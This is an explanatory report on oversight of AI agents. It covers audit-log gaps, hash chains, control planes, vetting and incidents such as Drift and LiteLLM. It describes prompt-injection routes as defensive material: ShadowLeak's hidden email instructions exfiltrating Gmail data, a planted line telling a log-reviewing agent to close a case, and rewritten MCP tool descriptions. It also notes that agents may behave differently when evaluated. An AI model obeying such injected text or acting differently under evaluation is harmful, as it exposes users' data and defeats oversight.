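Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had a different gap. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that left no entry in the audit log in August and September 2025. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations, published the new version and then extracted its data as an anonymous visitor, and none of these steps would have appeared in the log.

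Microsoft corrected all four, and Knowles's team at the monitoring company Datadog confirmed the fix in October 2025. By November, two of the four had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells tools that detect such changes, but its account gives the dates of the tests and enough detail for others to repeat them. A customer that checks its supplier's log only when it buys the product could easily miss a gap that returns a month after the fix.

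Some agents were missing from compliance records by design. In late March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which corporate customers use to retrieve records. Cowork stored conversations on employees' own computers, and administrators could not export them centrally. Anthropic told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work.

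Customers could use a separate stream of events in the meantime. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced an expansion of that stream to show, among other things, whether a person had approved each action. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced a beta that returns the prompts, responses and tool activity of each session.

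OpenAI's browser, Atlas, had a similar omission. In July 2026, OpenAI said Atlas produced no Compliance API logs and did not connect to the tools companies use for security monitoring and legal searches.

### What suppliers provide now

Customers can now retrieve much more information about their employees' use of AI than about agents they build themselves. Microsoft's and OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* describe the records below. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, reports the limit on OpenAI's API applications.

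| Supplier and date | What the customer can retrieve | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Who used Copilot and when, the files it read or changed, and warnings of detected injections | Records for outside AI applications cost extra and last 180 days |
| Anthropic, undated | On Enterprise plans, prompts, responses and tool calls from chats, Cowork and Claude Code | For agents built on the Claude Platform, no prompts or responses, only events such as new API keys and file downloads |
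| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | On Enterprise and Edu plans, logs of ChatGPT, custom agents, connectors and the programming agent Codex | Logs last 30 days and omit Atlas and applications built on the API |

The retailer's support agent is built on an API, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance records would leave out its conversations. The retailer can record them itself if it runs the harness, but if it uses Anthropic's managed service, it depends on the session history that Anthropic stores.

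Retention periods matter too. The courier's receipt took three weeks to arrive, and if it had taken six, the refund would have been gone from a 30-day log. OpenAI advises customers who want a longer history to download the logs continuously. Anthropic's simpler audit log covers 180 days, but *Access audit logs* notes that it contains only chat identifiers, not the text of the chats.

Default settings can leave out the details an investigator most needs. By default, Cowork's event stream includes each tool's name, whether it succeeded and how long it took, but not the tool's inputs. If the support agent's work were logged this way, the retailer would know that a refund succeeded, but not which order it was for or how much it was.

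### What a hash chain can prove

OpenAI describes its compliance logs as "immutable, append-only", meaning nobody can alter or delete an entry after it is written. A customer can't confirm this by reading the log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable, provided someone other than the log's keeper holds part of the evidence.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good function, changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the log's software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint.

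Simple arithmetic can stand in for a real hash function. Start from zero. For each refund, multiply the previous fingerprint by 9, add the amount and keep the last three digits. Now suppose that someone later changes the first refund in the log from £40 to £4:

| Refund | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| £40, changed to £4 | 40 | 4 |
| £25 | 385 | 61 |
| £30 | 495 | 579 |

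The change alters every later fingerprint. A dishonest supplier could recalculate the whole column, but if the retailer had received the number 495 on the day, it would know that someone had changed the log. If the supplier sent the latest fingerprint every hour, only entries added since the last one could be changed without detection.

The hash chain cannot detect an entry that was never recorded or was wrong when it was recorded. If the harness issues a £35 refund and never records it, the fingerprints for the other three refunds still match. If it records a £250 refund as £25, the chain preserves the wrong figure. In July 2025, Copilot's audit log lacked entries that had never been recorded, so a hash chain over that log would have passed every check.

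### Whose log to believe

The company that runs the harness has the most detailed record, but it often has a reason to present that record in its own favour. For example, if the company's faulty update caused the wrongful refund, its log is evidence against it. A log that the agent can access is even less reliable, because a hijacked agent may be able to change it. The agent's credentials should never allow it to edit or delete a log. OpenAI includes tampering with audit evidence among the attacks an organisation should test for.

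The supplier can't change the retailer's own gateway log, and the retailer can check that the log works by sending test calls. But the retailer also has a stake in any dispute, and its staff could edit the log. To help with this, the retailer can send the log's latest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The signature proves that the log existed in that form by that moment, so nobody can accuse the retailer of writing it after the complaint. It doesn't prove that the entries are true or complete, since the service never sees the refunds.

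Missing entries are usually found by comparing logs from companies that can't edit each other's records. Suppose a retailer's harness log lists 1,940 refunds in a month and an outside payment company lists 1,947. Seven refunds either bypassed the harness or never reached its log, and the retailer can look up each one. The payment company's list is hard to dispute because the company has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts.

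The database's own log allows the same comparison for customer records. *Securing Claude Cowork*, from the vendor Harmonic Security, gives similar advice about Anthropic's agent for the messaging service Slack. It says that the agent has no Compliance API coverage and that the logs of the services it connects to are the authoritative record of its actions.

The retailer has far fewer records to compare for the text that the model read. Only the harness and the model supplier have the full prompt, and on a supplier's platform one company may run both the harness and the model. The retailer should therefore keep the gateway, payment and database logs itself wherever it can. It should treat the supplier's harness log as useful evidence about causes, but not as proof that nothing else happened.

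### What logging costs

Full prompts are the most useful part of the harness log and the most sensitive. In a year, the retailer would store copies of 120,000 emails, including the private details customers put in them, plus the records the agent looked up. A thief who can't get into the customer database might try the log instead. A customer's details may also remain in the log after the retailer deletes her record.

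OpenAI warns that stored prompts can create privacy obligations and recommends keeping references and decisions, with as little content as possible. Logs that omit content can still contain personal data. For example, Cowork's event stream always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, and its error messages can repeat part of a request.

Collecting less also makes some investigations impossible, such as the test with and without the small print. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ticket number, email ID, rule and amount for years, and the full prompts for perhaps 60 days in a separate store that only a few investigators can open. The retailer could keep a prompt longer if someone disputes the refund.

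Logs can also carry an attack to the agent that reviews them. OpenAI suggests using agents to help reconstruct incidents, but an agent that reads the log of the toaster refund will also read the small print. An attacker who expects this could add a sentence saying that the refund was an authorised test and the reviewer should close the case. Log entries that contain customers' text are therefore untrusted input, even though they come from the retailer's own system. The reviewing agent should have read-only access and no power to close a case. OpenAI would limit automated responses to narrow containment steps that people approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgment.

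Even a complete and accurate log doesn't stop the action it records. At best, an entry prompts someone to block the next one, such as another bad refund. Alerts can limit the loss by shortening the time to detection, but only if entries arrive quickly. When Knowles's team tested Copilot Studio, they waited 24 hours before concluding that an entry was missing, because entries can take that long to appear in Microsoft's log.

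## What does an in-house control plane add, and what does it cost?

Without a control plane, blocking the next bad refund may require an employee to change a limit in the payment system, cancel tokens on another server and find out which supplier runs the agent. A control plane lets the employee do all of this in one place. It consists of the components that decide and record what agents may do, and the retailer keeps it separate from the harness and tools that do the work.

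### Seven parts

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every agent and tool, with a named owner | Staff may overlook an agent that still has a working key |
| Agent identity | Gives each agent its own credential | Logs show only a shared account |
| Policy engine | Compares each tool call with written rules | Each team writes its own limits into its own agent |
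| Gateway | Receives tool calls and allows, refuses or holds them | Tools accept calls that no rule has covered |
| Credential broker | Keeps the lasting keys and issues short-lived, narrow ones | The agent's machine holds a key to every refund |
| Approval queue | Shows staff the calls that need a decision | Staff approve everything or nothing |
| Stop switch | Blocks an agent's calls and cancels its credentials | Staff have to shut off each tool separately |

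Suppose a customer writes that her £120 coffee grinder has stopped working. The support agent may refund up to £50 unattended, so this refund needs a person:

1. The help desk software opens a ticket and assigns it to the support agent, which the inventory lists with three permitted tools.
2. The model requests a £120 refund. The harness sends the request to the gateway with the agent's own credential.
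3. The gateway looks up the credential in the inventory. If the retailer had retired this agent, the request would end here.
4. The policy engine finds that the order is hers and that nobody has refunded it, but that the amount is above £50. The gateway puts the request in the approval queue.
5. An employee looks at the order, the amount and the customer's photograph, and approves. Her approval covers only this request, so the harness can't use it for £1,200.
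6. The gateway applies the rules again, because a colleague may have refunded the order by phone in the meantime.
7. The credential broker obtains a token for £120 on this order, using the token exchange described earlier. If it had done so before the approval, a valid token might have existed for hours before anyone needed it.
8. The refund tool pays, and the gateway records the request, the rule, the employee's name and the result.

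The model takes part only in step 2, and steps 3 to 8 are the same whether the harness belongs to the retailer or to a supplier.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Suppose an employee notices that the agent is paying refunds it shouldn't. If she shuts down only the harness, copied tokens still work, and a colleague may approve a bad refund already in the queue. If she cancels only the payment credentials, the refunds fail, but the harness keeps reading emails and sending them to the model supplier. It may also keep answering customers, because the mail tool uses a different credential.

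In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for calls to models, with a credential-stealing program inside. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told affected users both to remove the malicious file and to replace every password and key on the machine. Deleting the file alone would not have protected the keys it had already sent out. PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, adds in its *Incident Report* (2026) that a thief can use a long-lived token much later, even if its owner never noticed the theft.

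The employee should probably cancel the credentials first, because that works even if the harness doesn't respond. Next she can block the agent at the gateway, clear its approval queue and stop the harness, keeping its memory and logs for the investigation. One switch can do all of this if the retailer runs every part. If a supplier runs the harness, the retailer's switch can do everything except stop the harness and preserve the supplier's logs.

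If the attacker may have reached the credential broker, short-lived tokens don't help. The retailer has to replace the long-lived payment key, which interrupts every other system that uses it. A separate long-lived key for each agent would limit that disruption.

### Why should the retailer own it?

The retailer might later buy an invoice agent from a second supplier and a programming agent from a third. Each product has its own settings, so a rule such as "never pay into a bank account whose details changed in the past two days" would need three versions, and one product might not support it. With its own policy engine, the retailer writes the rule once for every agent whose payments pass through the gateway.

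A second reason for an in-house control plane is that it works independently of the supplier's checks. Suppose a faulty update raises the limit in a supplier's refund check from £50 to £500. If the supplier's dashboard takes its data from the same check, it will show refunds between those amounts as permitted. The retailer's gateway would still refuse refunds over £50 and record the attempts. Even without a fault, a supplier that sells its agent on how many tasks it completes has some reason not to make its checks too strict.

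In *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, the research firm Forrester argues for separate oversight of agents. It sorts the software that companies use for agents into "planes". Products in the build plane create agents, and those in the orchestration plane fit agents into business processes. Forrester wants oversight to sit outside both, so that a company can still monitor and intervene when an agent or its runtime behaves unpredictably. It compares this with Airbnb, where an independent system halts experiments if important metrics drift too far, and with JPMorgan, where a separate group validates the models that product teams build.

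These are analogies, and Forrester offers no measurements of agents with and without such oversight. They also support separating the control plane from the agents better than they support owning it. Airbnb and JPMorgan check their own work through a separate system or group. A control plane hosted by a company that supplies none of the retailer's agents would meet Forrester's condition, but one that the retailer runs itself might not if the same engineer maintains the harness and the refund rules and can change both without review.

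Much of the case for running a control plane in-house comes from companies that sell self-hosted ones, such as Stacklok. Its *Who actually needs a self-hosted AI control plane?* argues that a supplier's compliance report describes its controls but does not let customers inspect them. A customer that runs the control plane on its own machines can see where each component runs and which outside addresses it can reach. That is an advantage, although a list of network routes doesn't reveal flaws in the code.

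Stacklok also concedes that a hosted control plane is a reasonable choice for companies that have no platform team and whose agents handle only data they would trust to an outside cloud. This concession goes against its commercial interest, so it deserves more weight than the rest of the article. Its list of reasons to insist on self-hosting is less selective, because it includes handling customer records, which almost every business does.

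Ownership can also make it easier to change supplier. If the rules, tool connections and credentials are on the retailer's side, a new supplier's agent can use the same gateway. Senior Executive's *How AI Control Planes Balance Security, Speed and Flexibility* (2026) collected opinions from ten practitioners, several of whom work for cloud companies or consultancies that could profit from such projects. Bhubalan Mani, who leads supply chain technology at Garmin, warns that prompts and tools become tuned to one model. Without a set of tests for each use, he says, "no lock-in" is "a slide, not a capability". The retailer could use the same 500 old emails for these tests as for comparing an open-weight model with a closed one.

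### What the gateway cannot see

All of these benefits depend on the agent's actions passing through the gateway. Suppose the retailer has switched on the agent built into its help desk software, and the supplier keeps a copy of the customer file. When an email arrives, the agent looks up the customer in the supplier's copy, writes a reply and sends it from the supplier's mail server. The retailer's gateway receives none of this traffic, so it may have no record of the incident if a malicious email makes the agent send 50 customers' addresses to an attacker.

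The retailer's gateway can apply its usual rules to the refund, because the supplier's software has to request it from the payment system behind that gateway. But the request contains only an order number and a sum, with nothing about the email that led to it. For the customer file, the retailer's only real protection is to give the supplier less data, such as the past 90 days of orders instead of all 200,000 records.

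Like a scoped API, a gateway cannot detect a wrongful purpose behind a permitted request. In *The Control Plane Is the Perimeter*, Bowen compares a hijacked agent to an insider who acts within permissions the company granted, and claims that an external gateway has "nothing to say" about this threat. That claim is too strong, since an external gateway can still block requests outside those permissions. Writing for Prediction Guard, which sells a self-hosted control plane, Bowen concludes that governance belongs inside the customer's own boundary. But moving the gateway inside doesn't solve the problem, because an internal gateway can't distinguish a fraudulent £40 refund on a valid order from a legitimate one either.

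According to Bowen, a guide from Anthropic suggests asking whether each control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Telling staff to connect agents through the gateway does neither, because a busy developer can ignore the instruction. If the payment system accepts only tokens from the credential broker, an agent that bypasses the gateway can't pay anyone unless it has stolen a valid token or the long-lived key.

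Tools can also change after the retailer approves them. Mani points out that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in integrity check, so an approved server can later rewrite its tools' descriptions. The model reads those descriptions, so a new one could contain an injection. He recommends storing a hash of the approved list and blocking the tools if the current list no longer matches. This catches a changed description, but it would miss a refund tool that starts paying twice while its description stays the same. The retailer would have to find the duplicate refunds in the payment records.

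### An audit of one local agent runtime

When the retailer runs its own harness and control plane, it also becomes responsible for their flaws. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through messaging apps and can use the files, browser and passwords stored there. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) examined the flaws reported in its code.

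The University at Buffalo team collected the project's 602 published security advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the fix and 26 because the changed files contained no code their tools could scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common type was authorization bypass (77 cases), in which someone gets past the check on what they are allowed to do. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, and 30 let an attacker insert system commands.

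For each flaw, the team took the code as it stood before the fix and tested whether two widely used scanners would have raised a warning. They also wrote their own rules, using only the 229 advisories from before 1 April, and tested them once on the 217 later ones:

| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the team's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

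Together, the standard rules found only 31.3%, even though any warning in a file that the fix had changed counted as a success. A retailer that got a clean result from an ordinary scan of this software would therefore have learned very little.

The added rules find more flaws but also produce many false alarms. On the full OpenClaw code of 5 June, Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 from each, and only six of the 50 matched the flaw the rule described. At ten minutes per warning, an engineer would need about 579 hours, or about 15 working weeks, to check all the Semgrep warnings. The rules that produced the most warnings found no real flaws in the sample, so she could save much of that time by starting with the narrower rules.

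The audit covers one project and only flaws that someone reported, so it can't show whether self-run agents are less secure than suppliers' agents. Many people can inspect OpenClaw's code, while a supplier's harness may have just as many flaws that outsiders can't find. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls OpenClaw highly representative because companies often model their proprietary agents on such projects or copy code from them.

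Zhang and colleagues note that every stage of the runtime has the same privileges on the machine, so nothing inside the runtime stops a fault in one component from affecting the others. They describe how a permission check can run after the action it should have prevented. If the retailer's refund check is part of the harness, a flaw elsewhere in the harness may disable it. A gateway on another machine, with its own credentials, can still block the refund.

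But a control plane also concentrates risk. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 advisories up to mid-April, many of which are probably also in the Buffalo team's set. The connection to OpenClaw's central program, which OpenClaw also calls a gateway, was one of the two largest sources of flaws. An attacker who takes over this program can reach every component it connects. The retailer's credential broker would be at least as attractive a target.

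Reports of access problems are much more common than reports of oversight problems. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) puts 184 OpenClaw reports, or 35.3%, under access control and 18, or 3.5%, under missing logs, approvals or alerts. The oversight count may be low partly because researchers are less likely to report a missing feature than a way to break in. Still, the gap suggests that the retailer should restrict who can reach the agent before it buys a better dashboard.

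### Exposed, exploited and poisoned

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 copies reachable from the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a token, which prevented strangers who found them from operating them. At least 30% appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud, so "self-hosted" copies were again often on rented machines.

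The security firm SecurityScorecard later found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The firm linked 549 of them to earlier breach activity, which doesn't establish that OpenClaw caused the breaches. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes the exposure to badly configured containers, cloud deployment and users who opened the connection on purpose. Many of these users were probably hobbyists, but a small IT department could make the same mistakes.

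Attackers have also broken into servers that companies use to build agents. Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that, in March 2026, attackers began using a Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. In August, *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, warned of another flaw that let an attacker run any code on a default installation without logging in. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the US agency CISA had found evidence of real attacks.

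The attackers may want the keys more than the agent. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* describes vulnerable Langflow servers that the security company set up as decoys. One intruder got in through a third flaw and, over the next two weeks, installed remote-access software and a program that collects credentials. If the retailer's Langflow server held its long-lived payment key, such an intruder could issue refunds without hijacking a model.

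In the LiteLLM case, users installed the malicious code themselves. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and says they were quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Automated systems can download a package many times, so the number of affected organisations is unclear.

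PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were unaffected. For companies that ran LiteLLM themselves, exposure depended on whether they had fixed the version. Those that used the official container image were also unaffected, because it contained fixed versions of its components.

PyPI recommends pinning dependency versions and suggests waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days. That would have protected against the LiteLLM attack, but a three-day wait for the March Langflow fix would have left a server vulnerable for 52 hours after the attacks began. PyPI therefore advises letting security fixes skip the wait. The retailer needs someone who can tell an urgent fix from an ordinary update, including at weekends.

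### What does it cost to build and run?

Companies that build control planes seldom publish what they spent. Senior Executive's article gives no spending figure, but Mani says in it that authentication, routing and logging are "a quarter's work". He doesn't give the size of the team, and he considers these parts the easy ones. David Obasiolu, a consultant, says companies also need a permanent platform team to keep up with changes in agent software.

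A rough estimate for the retailer has to rest on assumptions. Suppose an engineer costs £90,000 a year including overheads, two engineers build the control plane in three months, and one then maintains it full-time. The build costs £45,000, or £15,000 a year over three years, and upkeep brings the total to £105,000 a year. The support agent handles 120,000 emails a year:

| Agents sharing the control plane equally | Yearly cost per agent | Cost per support email |
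|---|---|---|
| 1 | £105,000 | 88p |
| 3 | £35,000 | 29p |
| 10 | £10,500 | 9p |

If an employee costs £15 an hour and spends four minutes on an email, answering it by hand costs £1. A control plane for this agent alone would therefore use up most of the money the agent saves. It looks affordable with ten agents, but the real cost would fall less steeply than in the table because each agent needs its own rules and tests.

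One engineer also can't be available every night. If each person is on call one week in four, the retailer needs four people who understand the system. Andre Shojaie, founder of the consultancy HumanLearn, warns in the same article of "internal lock-in" when only a small group understands a system. The retailer could leave its supplier and then depend on two of its own engineers, who may quit.

Stacklok says that setting up the infrastructure can also delay a company without a platform team by months. If the support agent would save £8,000 a month, a three-month delay would cost £24,000. The retailer could avoid some of this cost by starting with the payment limit and the small service that holds the payment key, then adding the other parts when it buys more agents.

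People waiting for an email probably won't notice the delay from the extra checks. Bowen claims that Prediction Guard's product adds less than 200 milliseconds per request and costs at most a quarter as much as separate security products, but gives no measurements for either. An outage matters more, because tools that refuse every unchecked call stop working when the gateway does. At about 14 emails an hour, a four-hour outage would leave staff with about 56 emails to answer.

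### When staff go around it

If a control plane takes too long to approve agents, employees may turn to tools that nobody oversees. Suppose the retailer's marketing team wants an agent to sort product complaints and hears that approval will take three months. Someone may buy an online agent with a company card and connect it to the shared mailbox. That agent also reads strangers' emails, but it isn't in the inventory, no rule covers it, and the stop switch doesn't affect it.

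Several practitioners in Senior Executive's article worry about gateways that slow developers down, and one calls a badly run control plane "a very expensive tollbooth". They offer no measurements, so it's unclear how often people bypass a gateway. OpenClaw's growth in January does show how quickly people can install an agent when they want one, though Censys doesn't report how many did so at work. A review that blocks two risky agents but leads five teams to use unapproved ones may well increase the risk.

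The retailer can make the official route faster by preparing a few standard designs. An agent that only reads the public product catalogue could get approval the same day, while one that reads outsiders' emails and can spend money would need a full review. The retailer can also make its database and payment system accept only tokens from the broker. Marketing's unapproved agent could still read the shared mailbox, but it couldn't look up a customer or issue a refund.

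This doesn't stop an employee from pasting a customer's email into a chatbot on her own phone. The retailer can forbid that, but the rule will probably work better if the retailer also gives her an approved tool that is nearly as convenient.

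## What can vetting establish about a third-party agent?

A supplier will often run the convenient tool that the retailer approves for its staff. The retailer's gateway then covers only calls to the retailer's own systems, and the retailer depends on vetting for everything else. Suppose the retailer is considering a ready-made version of its support agent from a help desk software company. The supplier runs the harness on a cloud provider's servers and calls a third company's model.

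### What the usual checks cover

Companies vetted software suppliers long before agents existed, mostly with the same few methods:

| Method | What the retailer learns about the supplier | What it doesn't learn about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Which policies and controls the supplier claims to have | Whether the claims are true, and anything nobody thought to ask |
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | Whether an outside auditor found security controls in place | How the model responds to a malicious email |
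| Penetration test | Which weaknesses hired attackers found in the time they had | Its resistance to injection, unless the testers tried it |
| Contract terms | What the supplier must report, delete and pay for | Whether anything would stop a bad refund |
| Yearly review | What has changed since last year | What will change next month |

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant tests the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The accountant might pick 25 people who left the supplier and check that it closed their accounts on time. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification means an auditor found that the supplier looks for and deals with its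 risks in an organised way. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

This evidence is useful because a company that forgets to close old accounts probably makes other mistakes too. But neither standard requires the auditor to test whether the agent follows instructions hidden in an emailed complaint, so a supplier with a spotless report could still have an agent that gives customers' addresses to anyone who asks.

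A SOC 2 report may also exclude the controls of the company that runs the model. Under the carve-out method, the report describes a subcontractor's role, but the accountant doesn't test its controls. Many reports list controls that the customer has to operate, such as limiting what a payment key can do.

Penetration testers usually have a week or two, and the customer normally receives only a summary of their findings. The retailer should ask whether the testers attacked the agent through emails, attachments and stored memory, or only tried the login page and the servers.

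A contract gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but often a weak one, because many contracts limit what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the limit is one year's fees, £30,000, and a leak of all 200,000 customer records costs the retailer £2 per record in letters, phone calls and legal advice. The retailer loses £400,000 and recovers at most £30,000.

### An agent can change between reviews

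Suppose the retailer finishes its yearly review in January, and in February the supplier switches to a cheaper model. Models differ greatly in how easily an email can hijack them, so the January test results may now be of little use. Everything the supplier wrote in January was true, but the retailer now has a different agent. Adding a tool or rewriting the system prompt can have the same effect.

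Subcontractors change too. Between February and May 2026, the sales software company Salesloft announced three new subprocessors (subcontractors that handle customers' personal data) on its *Trust Center*, the page where it publishes its security documents. One of the three was a chatbot company. A customer that reads about its suppliers only in January would have learned of these additions up to 11 months late.

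Separation between customers is especially hard to check from outside. The supplier's platform may hold emails, memories and credentials for hundreds of businesses, and the retailer can't test this separation by attacking other customers. It can ask for two trial accounts and try to reach one from the other. This would catch an agent that mixes up two customers' memories, but it wouldn't show what an intruder could take from the supplier's own cloud account, where all customers' credentials may be stored together.

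Even a thorough test of the agent has limits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warns that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". It explains that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The agencies give no measurements, and "nearly impossible" may overstate the difficulty for an agent with three tools and a narrow job. But the warning about wording fits Leong's experiment, where the results depended heavily on how the instruction was phrased.

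### Six questions for the support agent

The usual checks are still a sensible start. For an agent, the retailer should add questions about what the software does, and test the answers where it can:

| Question | A useful answer | How the retailer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | A list of everything that can enter the prompt, including attachments, web pages and stored memory | Put an unusual product name in an attachment and see whether it appears in the reply |
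| What can it do without approval? | Every tool and its limits, including tools that are on by default | Request a £51 refund on a test order |
| How did it do against attackers who adapt? | The number of attempts, the method and the exact model version | Send its own injections to a trial account |
| What notice will the supplier give of changes? | 30 days for a new model, tool or subcontractor, with the old version available meanwhile | Rerun a fixed set of test emails every week |
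| Which logs can the retailer get? | Full prompts and tool calls, kept for longer than a dispute takes | Compare the log of a test refund with the payment system |
| How quickly can someone cancel its access? | A time in minutes that also holds on a Sunday night | Hold a drill |

Suppliers often forbid customers to attack their services without consent, so the retailer should get permission for these tests in the contract.

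A perfect test result can still leave a substantial risk of hijacking. Suppose the supplier reports that none of 500 attacks succeeded. If each attack had a 0.6% chance of working, independently of the others, all 500 would still fail about 5% of the time, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, 50 malicious emails a month would give a 26% chance of at least one hijack each month. This estimate assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers. If the testers used a fixed list of old attacks, the result is much weaker evidence of safety.

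The weekly test emails can reveal changes that the supplier may not think worth announcing. The retailer could send 20 ordinary complaints and 20 with harmless injections, all from an invented customer with invented orders. If the agent obeys an injection this week that it had refused for six months, something has changed, and the retailer can switch off refunds while it asks the supplier about the change.

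The longer it takes to cancel a hijacked agent's access, the more money the retailer can lose. With the earlier limits of £50 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, a hijacked agent with a general payment key can pay out £1,000 an hour, or £12,000 if the supplier's emergency line takes 12 hours to respond. If the agent needs tokens from the retailer's own authorization server, the retailer can stop issuing them without calling the supplier.

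A large supplier may refuse to answer most of these questions for a customer with 10,000 emails a month. That doesn't prove the agent is unsafe, since the supplier may treat every small customer the same way. But the retailer would be buying an agent it can't assess, so it should limit the agent's access.

### How Drift exposed its customers' data

The theft of tokens from Drift in 2025 is the best test so far of what vetting achieves. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use mostly to talk to potential buyers. It used OAuth tokens to connect to many customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer and sales records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept the tokens in Drift's Amazon cloud environment.

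From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, which stores program code. They downloaded code and added a guest user, and later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

From about 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers counted the records of each type, downloaded users' details and support cases, and searched the results for passwords and cloud keys that would get them into further systems. No model had to follow a malicious instruction, so a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the theft.

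On 20 August, 12 days after the theft began, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft said at first that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. By 28 August, Google had found that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

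The number of organisations that lost data is uncertain. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had publicly said they were caught up in the attacks. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, but that figure isn't a count of thefts, because it includes targets whose defences stopped the attack.

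Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that Salesloft "passed our security questionnaire" and probably hundreds of others. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but it left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The attackers used the token to take contact details and the text of some support cases. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the theft had ended.

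Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried its token too. They failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from listed internet addresses. Okta calls this the most important control that prevented a breach in *The Salesloft incident* (2025), but concedes that many suppliers of online software don't offer the feature. Setting it up takes work, because every supplier has to say which addresses it uses. The control might have failed if the attackers had sent their requests from inside Drift's own cloud environment, since those could have come from a permitted address.

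Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that requested it. The program then proves with every request that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. Okta has a commercial interest in this method because its products support it, but the idea is sound as long as the thief doesn't also get the key.

The simplest protection was to give Drift less access. The security firm Sophos says in *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) that it used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. The same notice covers Secureworks, which had shut down its Drift account and all the account's connections in April.

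So only Salesloft could have protected the stored tokens better, but each customer controlled what its token could reach and could cancel it on the day it stopped using Drift. Salesforce customers could also restrict the addresses from which their tokens could be used. The same measures would have helped again soon afterwards. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes attackers stealing and reusing tokens from Gainsight, another online service, starting in late October 2025. The retailer should take all three measures for its support agent.

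### ShadowLeak and the supplier's network

In September 2025, the security firm Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources and writes a report. The attack worked when a user had connected the agent to her Gmail account. Radware's researchers sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked the agent to research her inbox, it read the email, collected personal details from other messages and opened a web address on the researchers' server that contained those details in encoded form. The researchers could then read the details in the server's log.

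The request came from OpenAI's computers, so it would not have passed through a firewall or filter on the user's employer's network or appeared in the employer's network logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it. The attack was a demonstration rather than a known theft, but the same path could exist in any agent that reads private messages and opens web pages on a supplier's servers.

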